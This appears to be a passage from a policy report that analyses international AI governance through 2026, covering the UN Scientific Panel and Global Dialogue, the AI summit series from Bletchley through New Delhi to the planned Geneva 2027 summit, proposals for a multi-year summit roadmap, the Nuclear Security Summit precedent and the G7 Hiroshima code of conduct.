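- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models, which anyone can download
- loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development

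For each area, the contributors say what is at stake and which research they consider most urgent. On child safety, they conclude that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot remove. Officials could act on this conclusion now. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability.

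They nevertheless call the text "not a policy document" and do not rank the seven areas, each of which has four to seven urgent directions. A research minister with money for one international programme would have more than thirty directions to choose from and no advice on how to choose.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through a resolution that member states adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and is co-chaired by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. It published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Ressa said the panel had written the report in about a month and a half.

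The Panel covers much more ground than Bengio's other report, from crop forecasting to the survival of small languages. Its most useful finding for setting priorities is that most countries cannot manage alone. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

The resolution limits the Panel to non-military matters, and its members take this to exclude malicious uses of biology and chemistry that concern the military domain. They can therefore study a terrorist's use of a chatbot but not a rival state's weapons programme, which may worry a defence ministry more.

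The Panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". At the launch, according to a United Nations transcript, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. The question was pointed because the US government had restored access to two Anthropic models the night before. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that staying out of policy made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. She also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people had to accept everything in it.

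The members did not always keep to the rule. They call a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option" and suggest building more national and regional AI safety institutes. These are mild recommendations, but a government that opposed a larger UN role could reasonably cite them as breaches of the rule.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, made several more serious objections:

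- The Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and it publishes no declarations of members' interests.
- The resolution asks it to document disagreement, but the report presents one smooth consensus.
- It criticises developers for assessing their own models, and then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.
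- It does not explain how the members chose and ranked their topics.

Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. Oweke adds in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the Panel's forty members have their main job at a large American technology company.

The complaint about unpublished declarations of interests is the most convincing and the easiest to fix. The World Health Organization and the European Medicines Agency both require such declarations, and the Panel's short timetable did not prevent it from publishing them. Tucker and colleagues' claim that the report gives everyday harms too little attention is less persuasive, because the report discusses children, language and deepfakes at length. But they are right that readers cannot tell why the topics are in that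 order, which matters if governments are going to treat the order as a ranking.

### Fifteen hundred answers

While the scientists were writing, the UN asked anyone interested what its new Global Dialogue on AI Governance should achieve, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries get the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

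Respondents chose themselves, so their answers can't be read as an opinion poll. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, civil society sent the largest share of submissions, and more than half came from Asia and Africa. Many of the answers are also hard to place on one scale because they address different issues, such as what to forbid and who should be involved. Asked what would make the Dialogue a success, the Global South Alliance (2026), a civil society group, wanted agreed "red lines" around practices that nobody should accept. CCIA, an American technology trade association, wanted industry to take part on an equal footing with governments (*Written Submission on the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

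Governments may have ranked capacity-building first even if they didn't think the risks were small. Most of them have no frontier developer to regulate, and the safety of a model depends mostly on decisions in a few other countries. But they can gain training and computing power from an international agreement, so it would make sense for them to name capacity-building when asked where cooperation would help.

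The two priorities also overlap more than the ranking suggests. If most countries cannot assess a frontier model, training people to test one both builds capacity and improves safety. A host that wants support from both groups could start with this training, whereas spending the same money on ordinary office software would satisfy only the governments.

The Dialogue's priorities were closer to the governments' order. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the Dialogue's recurring themes as bridging divides, building capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and promoting cooperation.

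### Evidence without a ranking

Scientific bodies describe the risks but do not rank the possible government responses. Governments choose their responses at political meetings without such a ranking. The studies and the consultation support this, with two partial exceptions.

| Source | What it covers | What it puts in order |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Severity and likelihood of eight risks | Nothing |
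| Bucknall and colleagues | Dangers of cooperating in four areas | Two areas ahead of the other two, on cost alone |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Research needs in seven policy areas | Urgent research ahead of the rest, but not area against area |
| UN Panel | Opportunities and risks in seven domains | Nothing |
| UN consultation | What respondents wanted from one meeting | Topics, by popularity within each group |

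There is a good case for separating the assessment of evidence from policy recommendations. A government that dislikes a recommendation will attack the evidence behind it, and other governments will then suspect that the evidence is biased. In climate science, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers line by line, and Oweke writes that this has become harder as climate change has become more political. The panel's reports also take six to seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI.

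Ranking actions also requires choices that scientists have no special right to make. Suppose one joint project would slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and another would protect millions of children from abuse now. Evidence can show the size of each effect, but someone still has to decide how much a small chance of a very large harm should count. People expect elected governments to make that decision and answer for it.

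The arrangement is weak because nobody has the job of connecting the Panel with the Dialogue. Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where the Panel would hand its findings to the Dialogue, but the Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns that scientists who are completely isolated from governments can become irrelevant to them. The bloc had wanted governments to have a limited way to guide the Panel, but richer countries refused.

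Scientists could help rank joint projects by how well they serve a goal, while governments decide whether that goal is the priority. For example, governments could ask which of five projects would do most to stop a novice from making a pathogen, and at what cost. Governments already help to set the questions for the climate panel and its counterpart on biodiversity. The AI Panel has said it will take on new tasks from member states, so a member state could propose a ranking of this kind next year.

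A shortage of evidence might be a greater obstacle than the rules. The Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that they rarely measure their real-world effects. Nobody can rank joint actions well without knowing which ones work. The Panel plans a separate brief on this, and the United Nations (2026) expects the Panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, January 2026) had proposed a faster route, with the Dialogue identifying its own priorities and turning them into a sequenced roadmap.

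### Where the assessments agree

The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel raise many of the same concerns. Tanner and colleagues list job disruption, biological threats, loss of personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. The Report and the Panel also both find that the tools for measuring and reducing risks before release are not good enough.

This counts for less than it might because the same people wrote much of the material. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the Panel, sat on the committees for both Singapore texts and co-wrote the study of rivals. The first Singapore draft drew on the safety report, and the Panel repeatedly cites that report. But Bengio could not have imposed his views on the Panel's members, who include scientists from China, Iran, Russia and the United States. Ressa said national differences had not been the hardest part.

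The texts diverge most on biological weapons. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that a major AI-enabled attack may be possible "within months or years". The Panel, publishing the same month, agreed that AI was lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the risk.

On practical steps, the overlap is narrower and more useful. The 2026 Singapore text names five needs that recur in every policy area:

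- agreed risk thresholds
- secure facilities where outsiders can test models
- better safety management inside companies
- shared reporting of incidents
- hardware that lets a company or state prove it is keeping a promise without revealing secrets

Bucknall and colleagues placed thresholds, incident reporting and proof of compliance in the two areas they considered easier for rivals to cooperate on. The Panel objects to companies setting their own thresholds and calls for larger incident databases.

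Incident reporting looks like the best place for countries to start cooperating. The same model runs in many countries, so a fault that appears in one may soon appear in others, and no single government will see every case. Rivals could agree on what counts as an incident without showing each other their models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with that definition, and Tanner and colleagues report that New York and California have already coordinated on one. Reporting deadlines will be harder to align, because the two states and the EU have already set different ones.

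## Plans for a multi-year agenda and the New Delhi summit, 2025 to 2026

Governments arrived at the Paris summit without the shared risk thresholds they had promised, and no one was responsible for asking why. Each host chose its own agenda, and according to GovAI's *The AI Summit Series*, written before the Paris summit, there were no public plans for anything after it. To address this, Velasco and colleagues proposed in January 2025 that governments agree on a roadmap covering several years of summits, which a committee would keep up to date. They wrote their memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University.

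Thirty people put their names to the memo, though they did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. They included Bengio, two Google DeepMind staff, researchers from Beijing and Shanghai, and Henry de Zoete, who had advised the British prime minister on AI and co-led the UK's negotiations for the Seoul summit. Organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop on the proposals.

### Four ways to set the agenda

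Velasco and colleagues compared four models:

| Model | How it works | Strengths | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-led | The host chooses the topics and the results it wants | Clear ownership, and freedom to take up new concerns | Topics jump from year to year, and a new host may neglect unfinished work |
| Parallel workstreams | Separate groups, for instance of businesses or civil society, send recommendations to the main summit | Specialist knowledge, and work that continues when the summit's focus moves | Expensive to coordinate, and groups may work in isolation |
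| Three hosts planning together | Three successive hosts agree on an 18-month framework, and each sets its own priorities within it | Smoother handovers and a predictable agenda | The largest country may dominate, and hosts react more slowly to events |
| Steering committee | An international group sets long-term priorities, and the host chooses a focus within them | A long memory and expert advice | Members may disagree, one interest may capture the committee, and outsiders may get only token seats |

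The missing thresholds show how much the choice matters. France could drop them without explanation because the host controlled the agenda. With parallel workstreams, a group on thresholds could have kept drafting, although ministers might never have read the draft. If South Korea, France and India had agreed on a joint framework in mid-2024, France would have had to persuade the other two before dropping thresholds. A steering committee would have been the most likely to keep thresholds on the agenda, but it would also have given more governments a chance to block them, probably including the United States after January 2025.

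Velasco and colleagues took the idea of an 18-month framework from the European Union, where three countries in a row hold the presidency for six months each. The framework fits badly with the memo's recommendation to hold the AI summits once a year, because three annual summits span two years.

### The proposed roadmap

Velasco and colleagues settled on a mixture of the last two models. The past, present and next hosts would plan together as a troika, and a steering committee of leading AI countries would keep a multi-year roadmap and revise it regularly with expert advice.

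Each summit would have two tracks. In the core track, a small group of countries would negotiate on advanced AI, including its cross-border risks and differences between national regulations. The leading developers would take part, perhaps as observers. In the open track, a much larger group of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public interest and how it might affect society. The committee would set the agenda for the core track, and the host for the open track.

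The memo lists 15 possible core countries, along with the EU: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its tentative criteria for membership include a country's AI capabilities, regulations, concentration of experts and jurisdiction over leading developers. One table also lists computing power, with a question mark after it.

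Velasco and colleagues preferred a small permanent team to a full secretariat. The team would keep records and track promises from one summit to the next, alongside staff appointed by each host. A full secretariat would take money and long negotiations to create. It would also need to be based at an institution that everyone trusts, and the OECD, for example, does not include China.

The core countries would also hold a technical meeting between the annual summits to discuss an interim version of Bengio's scientific report, check progress on earlier promises and prepare for the next summit. A meeting like this in late 2024 would have been a good time to ask who was drafting the thresholds.

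Under the memo's timetable for setting this up, governments were to name the next three hosts and begin work on the secretariat within six months, then formalise membership and start joint planning within a year. The memo has no timetable for reducing any risk from frontier AI, because Velasco and colleagues designed a committee to write the roadmap rather than drafting it themselves.

They also left it unclear who would prevail in a dispute between the committee and a host. The committee would decide what the core track discussed, but hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables". A host that disliked an item on thresholds could therefore leave it on the agenda but keep it out of the deliverables.

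### Exclusion and lost flexibility

Velasco and colleagues expected critics to say the core group was a small club of rich countries deciding for everyone else. They replied that a smaller group is better at reaching agreements, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions dealing with wider AI issues. The open track would let those countries contribute, and regular reviews of the membership criteria could allow some to join the core group later.

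This plan handles efficiency well but fairness less well. The list of 15 includes no country from Africa or Latin America. Kenya, a member of the Network of safety institutes, could discuss AI in medicine but would have no vote on the rules for testing a model that its hospitals use. Adding a few rotating seats for regions without a frontier developer would not slow the committee much.

The other main objection is that a fixed agenda would make hosting less attractive, because governments spend money and political effort on a summit partly to shape it around their own priorities. Velasco and colleagues agreed, and warned that rigid rules could put countries off. They tried to limit this effect by giving the host control of the open track, keeping the secretariat small and reviewing the roadmap often enough to keep it from becoming outdated.

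They admitted that sustained political will mattered more than any particular design. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a roadmap would be most useful when a new host cared little about the previous host's work, and that host would also have the least interest in following it.

Another criticism is that a separate track for advanced AI divides the subject artificially, since the same model can help with both a cyberattack and a school lesson. Velasco and colleagues thought the division was still justified because no other forum focused on the most capable systems.

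### The Nuclear Security Summits

The Nuclear Security Summits are a precedent for a multi-year summit agenda on a dangerous technology. President Barack Obama hosted the first in Washington in April 2010, and others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Their narrow purpose was to keep plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb, away from terrorists.

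The 47 countries at the first nuclear security summit backed Obama's goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Alongside their communiqué, they issued a work plan with measures such as converting research reactors to safer fuel and ratifying a stronger treaty on protecting nuclear material. The plan was voluntary, like the AI declarations, but it was specific enough for officials to know what to do when they returned home.

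Countries also made individual pledges. In 2010 Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last shipment left in March 2012, days before leaders met in Seoul. Two American non-profit groups, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, tracked such pledges and found that countries had completed about four-fifths of the 2010 pledges within two years.

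Smaller groups went further through joint pledges, which diplomats called "gift baskets". In 2014, 35 countries promised to follow the security recommendations of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and to invite outside experts to review their arrangements. China and India joined in 2016. This is some of the best evidence that a small group can start with firm wording and attract larger countries later.

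The nuclear series also had a planned ending. In 2016 governments adopted action plans for five standing bodies and partnerships, including the UN, the IAEA and Interpol, and created a contact group of officials to continue the work. But handing work to a standing body did not guarantee that it would continue. One of the five, a partnership against nuclear terrorism that Russia and the United States co-chaired, suspended its meetings in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia had already boycotted the 2016 summit.

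AI summits could easily copy the joint pledges known as gift baskets, and the Bletchley testing statement was close to being one. The nuclear pledges were easy to complete because officials can weigh a stock of uranium, seal it and ship it away, which finishes the job at that site. This is much harder to reproduce with AI, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, and another developer may build an equally dangerous model a few months later.

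Another difference is that private companies own most frontier models, while states own or license nearly all weapons-usable material. A president can therefore promise to remove that material, but a government would need a law or the company's agreement to make an equivalent promise about AI.

The economic incentives differ even more. Countries did not profit from guarding uranium badly, but developers earn billions from frontier models, and governments hope for military and economic advantages from them. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, which had decades of experience with safeguards and security guidance before 2010. The UN's scientific panel studies AI and the Network improves tests, but neither has the authority to inspect a developer, and a final AI summit would have no obvious body to take over its unfinished work.

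### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, renamed the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first held outside the OECD countries, as the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) noted. The official count was 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley. Just before the summit began, *Do AI summits work?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, predicted that such a crowded event, with so many agendas, was unlikely to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. The think tank favored developing solutions in smaller settings first and using large gatherings to spread them.

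The declaration opens with a Sanskrit phrase meaning welfare and happiness for all. It has seven pillars, or "chakras":

- access to AI resources
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- science
- social empowerment
- human capital
- resilient and efficient systems

CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary. The declaration has no equivalent of the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm, even in its pillar on secure and trusted AI, where frontier risks would fit most naturally. It also does not address the dangerous capabilities that ministers named in Seoul or resume the work on thresholds.

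About ninety countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists among them the United Kingdom and the United States, the two governments that had refused to sign in Paris. The New Delhi text seems no clearer on global governance than the one Britain rejected in Paris, and Britain may have found less in it to object to.

Companies voluntarily committed to improve understanding of how people use AI, to help governments follow its effects on work, and to test AI systems in more languages and cultural settings. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, companies and governments would work together on test data and expertise for languages that existing evaluations neglect.

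The language commitment could improve safety as well as access. In the Network's tests, automated graders were less reliable in some languages, so better test data might help institutes catch dangerous behaviour. But participants kept "flexibility" in their tools and methods, which will make results harder to compare. Unlike the commitments from Seoul, neither promise involves withholding a dangerous model.

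India counted investment among the summit's main results. The IT minister, Vaishnaw, called the summit a "grand success" and put infrastructure commitments at more than $250 billion, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, credited India with a less Western-centred agenda, but reported criticism that companies had captured the summit and that organisers had physically excluded civil society. The Centre for Communications Governance's *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* found that the summit series as a whole lacked coherent organisation and gave academics and civil society only a limited role in shaping agendas and results.

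These criticisms weaken the case for openness over a small core group. People outside the 15 countries would have had little say in the core track that Velasco and colleagues proposed, but many of those who went to New Delhi had little say either. An open invitation has to come with a way to propose agenda items or comment on drafts.

### What governments took up from the memo

Velasco and a partly different group of co-authors published a review, *One Year Later*, on 15 July 2026. It welcomed the growth in participation but found that the summit series still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. It repeated most of the main recommendations from 2025. The table compares the 2025 proposals with what had happened or been scheduled by the time of the review.

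| Proposal in January 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep advanced AI at the centre | New Delhi spread its agenda over seven pillars |
| Separate core and open tracks | Not adopted |
| Choose hosts two years ahead | Partly adopted, with hosts announced up to 2028 |
| Small permanent secretariat | Not adopted |
| Multi-year roadmap and joint planning by three hosts | Agendas still driven by the host |
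| Annual summits with technical meetings in between | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva, and no regular technical meetings of the core group |

Governments accepted the proposal to name a future host, which took the least power away from anyone. It requires one government to volunteer, and the others don't have to agree on what that host should do. The other proposals would have required hosts to share control of the agenda or the guest list, or to pay for staff who answered to several governments.

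Even the hosts were not chosen through the bids and core-country vote that Velasco and colleagues' memo proposed. Switzerland volunteered, and under the memo's rules it could not have hosted because it is not on the list of core countries. It does fit the memo's preference for neutral venues that the major AI powers would be willing to attend.

The gaps between summits have also been growing, from six months before Seoul to sixteen before Geneva, which makes an interim meeting more useful. The Network can do some of the technical work at its meetings, but China is not a member, and Velasco and colleagues warned in 2025 that relying heavily on the Network could make China feel excluded.

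### Geneva in June 2027

The fifth summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, expressed Switzerland's interest in hosting at the Paris summit, and the Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, announced its intention to host in June 2025. By January 2026 it had secured the funding and was waiting for a final decision in New Delhi, according to the Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). President Guy Parmelin confirmed in New Delhi the following month that Geneva would host the summit.

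The theme of the Geneva AI Summit 2027 is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In August 2026 the Swiss government set two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promised that sponsors would not influence the agenda or political results.

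Rösti gave a few more details when he announced the date in July at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Switzerland wants everyone, including developing countries, to be able to take part in AI, and hopes to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses. Rösti also said that governance had to be operational.

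Frontier AI does not appear by name in either priority. "Safe use" could cover a company that uses a model carelessly, but some of the most serious problems arise earlier, for instance when a thief copies a model before its release. But the Federal Office of Communications described the framework as open enough to take account of new developments, so Switzerland could still add a session on frontier risks or invite a smaller group of countries to make firmer promises.

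International law may also have become less prominent. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council wrote that the summit would be a chance to highlight international law and fundamental rights, but neither phrase appears in the two August 2026 announcements. If Switzerland wants a legal text, it has experienced negotiators. Thomas Schneider, one of the officials preparing the summit, recalled in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that he led talks among 55 countries on a convention covering AI, human rights and democracy.

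Consultations began in spring 2026. Schneider helped moderate a workshop of about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* noted that the organisers also invited written submissions and sent the government a report. A series of "Road to Geneva" events followed. One, C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* conference on 10 November, was about countries that depend on American and Chinese models they do not control.

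These consultations started more than a year before the summit, much earlier than the UK's did for Bletchley. They could produce an agenda item with an owner and a date if Gianotti asks participating governments for one before the sherpas settle the text.

### The hosts after Switzerland

The United Arab Emirates is due to host the 2028 summit. Swissinfo reported that Parmelin named it when he announced the Geneva summit in New Delhi, and the July review by Velasco and colleagues also counted hosts up to 2028. The Emirati summit is less certain than the Swiss one, which has a date, a venue and a budget. The review mentioned no host for 2029.

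Other events with similar names can be confused with the Bletchley series. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, reported in its *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that Ireland and Saudi Arabia would both hold global AI summits later in 2026, but it expected these to be more regional. Neither belongs to the Bletchley series. The Swiss government counts Geneva as the fifth summit, directly after New Delhi.

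India, Switzerland and the Emirates could become the troika that Velasco and colleagues wanted. Switzerland worked closely with India before the New Delhi summit, and Swiss President Guy Parmelin looked forward to working with the Emirates. In October 2026 he called India a key partner for Geneva, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). So far the three have announced cooperation on hosting, but not a shared programme of work. They could start a roadmap by agreeing on two or three tasks to continue through 2028, and they would not need other governments' permission.

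### A public register of promises

Whoever sets the agenda needs to know which earlier commitments remain unfinished. In *The AI Action Summit*, written after the Paris summit, Partnership on AI called for a collective agenda and a clear roadmap, including a definite role for future summits. After the New Delhi summit, it pledged in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track progress on past and future summit commitments and to hold regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

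Large technology companies founded Partnership on AI in 2016, so it would be judging some of its own founders. It could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing the evidence behind each judgement and letting outsiders submit corrections. The permanent secretariat that Velasco and colleagues proposed would also have tracked commitments, but governments have not created it.

A useful register would give the exact promise, its owner, the due date and the evidence needed to show completion. Here is how five existing promises might look in one:

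| Promise | Owner | Due | Evidence of completion | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support independent testing of new models (Bletchley) | Ten companies | No date | Records of access for testers | Impossible to judge fully in public |
| Develop proposals on risk thresholds (Seoul) | 27 countries and the EU | Paris summit | A published proposal | Missed, with no new date |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | 16 companies, later 20 | Paris summit | The framework | Twelve published by September 2026 |
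| Publish more detailed guidance on testing (San Diego) | The Network | 2026 | The guidance | Done |
| Improve testing across languages (New Delhi) | Participating organisations | No date | None agreed | Impossible to judge |

Even blank or vague entries would be useful. A sherpa who had to enter the New Delhi language promise before the summit would have noticed that it had no date, and could have asked for one while the companies still wanted to be in the announcement.

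Governments would probably resist an official register that records missed deadlines, because any of them could be listed in it. The nuclear summits avoided this problem by having countries report on their own progress while outside groups checked the results. Switzerland could ask every participant for a one-page report by May 2027 and publish the reports unedited, along with a list of participants that did not send one.

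## Plans made by the G7, the United Nations and China

While each AI summit host was choosing its own agenda, the G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, the United Nations set up a yearly meeting on AI open to all its members, and China proposed a new international AI organisation. Only the G7's code covers frontier models in much detail, and the G7's leaders left it out of their June 2026 summit texts.

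### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, it published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code has eleven actions, under which a developer should:

- find, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with the help of outside testing
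- look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release
- publish what its systems can do, where they fall short and how people should use them
- share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers
- write and disclose policies for managing risk
- invest in security, including for model weights
- help users to identify AI-generated content, where this is technically feasible
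- give priority to research on safety and on risks to society
- build AI for problems such as climate change and disease
- support international technical standards
- protect personal data and intellectual property

The first action in the G7 code lists dangers to consider, including help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Ministers at Seoul named fewer dangers seven months later. The G7 set no thresholds for when a developer should hold back a model found to have one of these abilities.

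In December 2023 the G7 added a work plan to seek support for the code from other countries, encourage developers to adopt it, and work with international bodies on ways to monitor compliance. The first task went quickly, since supporting a voluntary code for companies requires little of a government. Japan launched a "Friends Group" for the process in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions.

Monitoring took longer, and the OECD did not open its reporting framework until February 2025. The framework is a seven-part questionnaire in which organisations describe how they identify risks; manage risks and protect information; inform the public about their systems; govern themselves and handle incidents; label AI-generated content; invest in safety research; and use AI for the wider good. Twenty organisations reported in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI,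 several Japanese companies, and smaller organisations that do not build frontier models.

Companies take part voluntarily and write their own answers, which nobody audits. A developer might report, for example, that it tests whether each major model can help with biological weapons, and perhaps name the outside experts who took part. Unless the developer volunteers more, readers do not learn how the latest model did or what result would have stopped its release.

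The questionnaire is still useful because everyone answers the same questions. The safety frameworks promised at Seoul follow no common outline, so a reader comparing two companies on security must search both documents for the relevant passages. With the OECD reports, the reader can compare the two answers directly and see whether either company avoided the question.

An updated questionnaire came out in May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. Tanner and colleagues report that it draws on more data sources, and that its supporters also want more organisations to adopt the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. Incident counts from different companies can be added together if the companies use the same categories.

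### The Evian summit

G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. Executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI joined them for a working lunch. According to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), the lunch was the second time in 52 years that G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with company representatives.

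Kirton, who studies the G7 at the University of Toronto, wrote during the summit that he thought the executives at the session could persuade President Trump that the United States needed its allies to protect its computer systems and its children. The leaders agreed on nine declarations, including one on a safer digital space for minors, with commitments on age-appropriate AI systems and AI-generated abuse images. They also discussed sharing information about incidents.

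But Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima process in the leaders' texts. Perhaps the leaders regarded it as technical work that no longer needed their attention, or perhaps one of them did not want it mentioned. The process can continue, because the OECD can run a questionnaire without a yearly endorsement. But the omission gives companies less reason to spend staff time on a voluntary report, because they will notice whether heads of government still care about it.

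The G7 has a good record of keeping its promises. By Kirton's figures, members complied with 74% of their past summit commitments on AI and quantum computing, and with 91% of the digital commitments they made in 2025. However, mild promises are easier to keep than demanding ones, and these scores cover what governments promised to do themselves, not whether developers follow the Hiroshima code.

### From the Global Digital Compact to a yearly Dialogue

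The UN's plan began with an advisory body of experts, which recommended in 2024 that the UN create a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. Governments accepted both ideas that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They left the details to later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led in New York from January 2025.

Negotiators found it hardest to agree on what the Dialogue should produce. They wanted it to contribute to the high-level review of the Compact due in 2027. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) traces how this planned contribution shrank over nine weeks. The first two versions in the table come from successive drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), and the third from the final resolution.

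| Version | What governments would produce before the review | Who would lead |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance | Two facilitators appointed for the purpose |
| 17 July 2025 | A negotiated declaration on priority areas, which companies and civil society could also endorse | The facilitators of the review |
| 26 August 2025 | "Common understandings" on priority areas, reached through consultations | The co-chairs of the second Dialogue |

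CADE reported that the idea of a resolution had been contentious. The July draft replaced it with a declaration, and by August governments no longer had to negotiate a text. They could agree to hold consultations without knowing the outcome, whereas with a resolution, those that disliked the idea would have had to fight over its wording.

What is left still matters, because it is close to the UK's promise of September 2023 to assess the most important areas for countries to work on together. This time the task has an owner and an approximate deadline. It also covers all of AI governance apart from military uses, so frontier risks will have to compete for a place with access, skills, human rights and open-source software. (The Security Council took up AI separately in September 2026.)

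The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits each Dialogue to two days and attaches it to an existing UN event. The Dialogue has no budget of its own. The Secretary-General has to staff it "within existing resources", and anything else depends on voluntary contributions.

### How the first Dialogue worked

In October 2025, the President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, as co-chairs, giving them eight months to prepare. They circulated a first draft of the themes and structure and said member states had received it well, according to *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. Six months of consultations followed.

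The co-chairs settled on four themes:

- the opportunities AI offers and its effects on society
- the divide between countries that have AI capacity and those that don't
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

The choice of themes was political. Joris de Mooij wrote in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, that getting to Geneva had taken careful deliberation to keep the support of every member state, including over how to group the subjects.

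López wanted tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. In remarks published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Tammsaar hoped the Geneva meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", presumably a reference to the city where countries signed the UN Charter in 1945.

The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE counted delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 people. It was the first meeting on AI governance open to every UN member on equal terms along with companies and civil society.

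The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU warned against a race to the bottom. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for every AI data centre to run on renewable energy by 2030. Experts discussed the meeting off the record that month, in a session summarised by Tanner and colleagues. Several called the result a glass half full, while others thought the talks had stayed abstract and the path forward was unclear.

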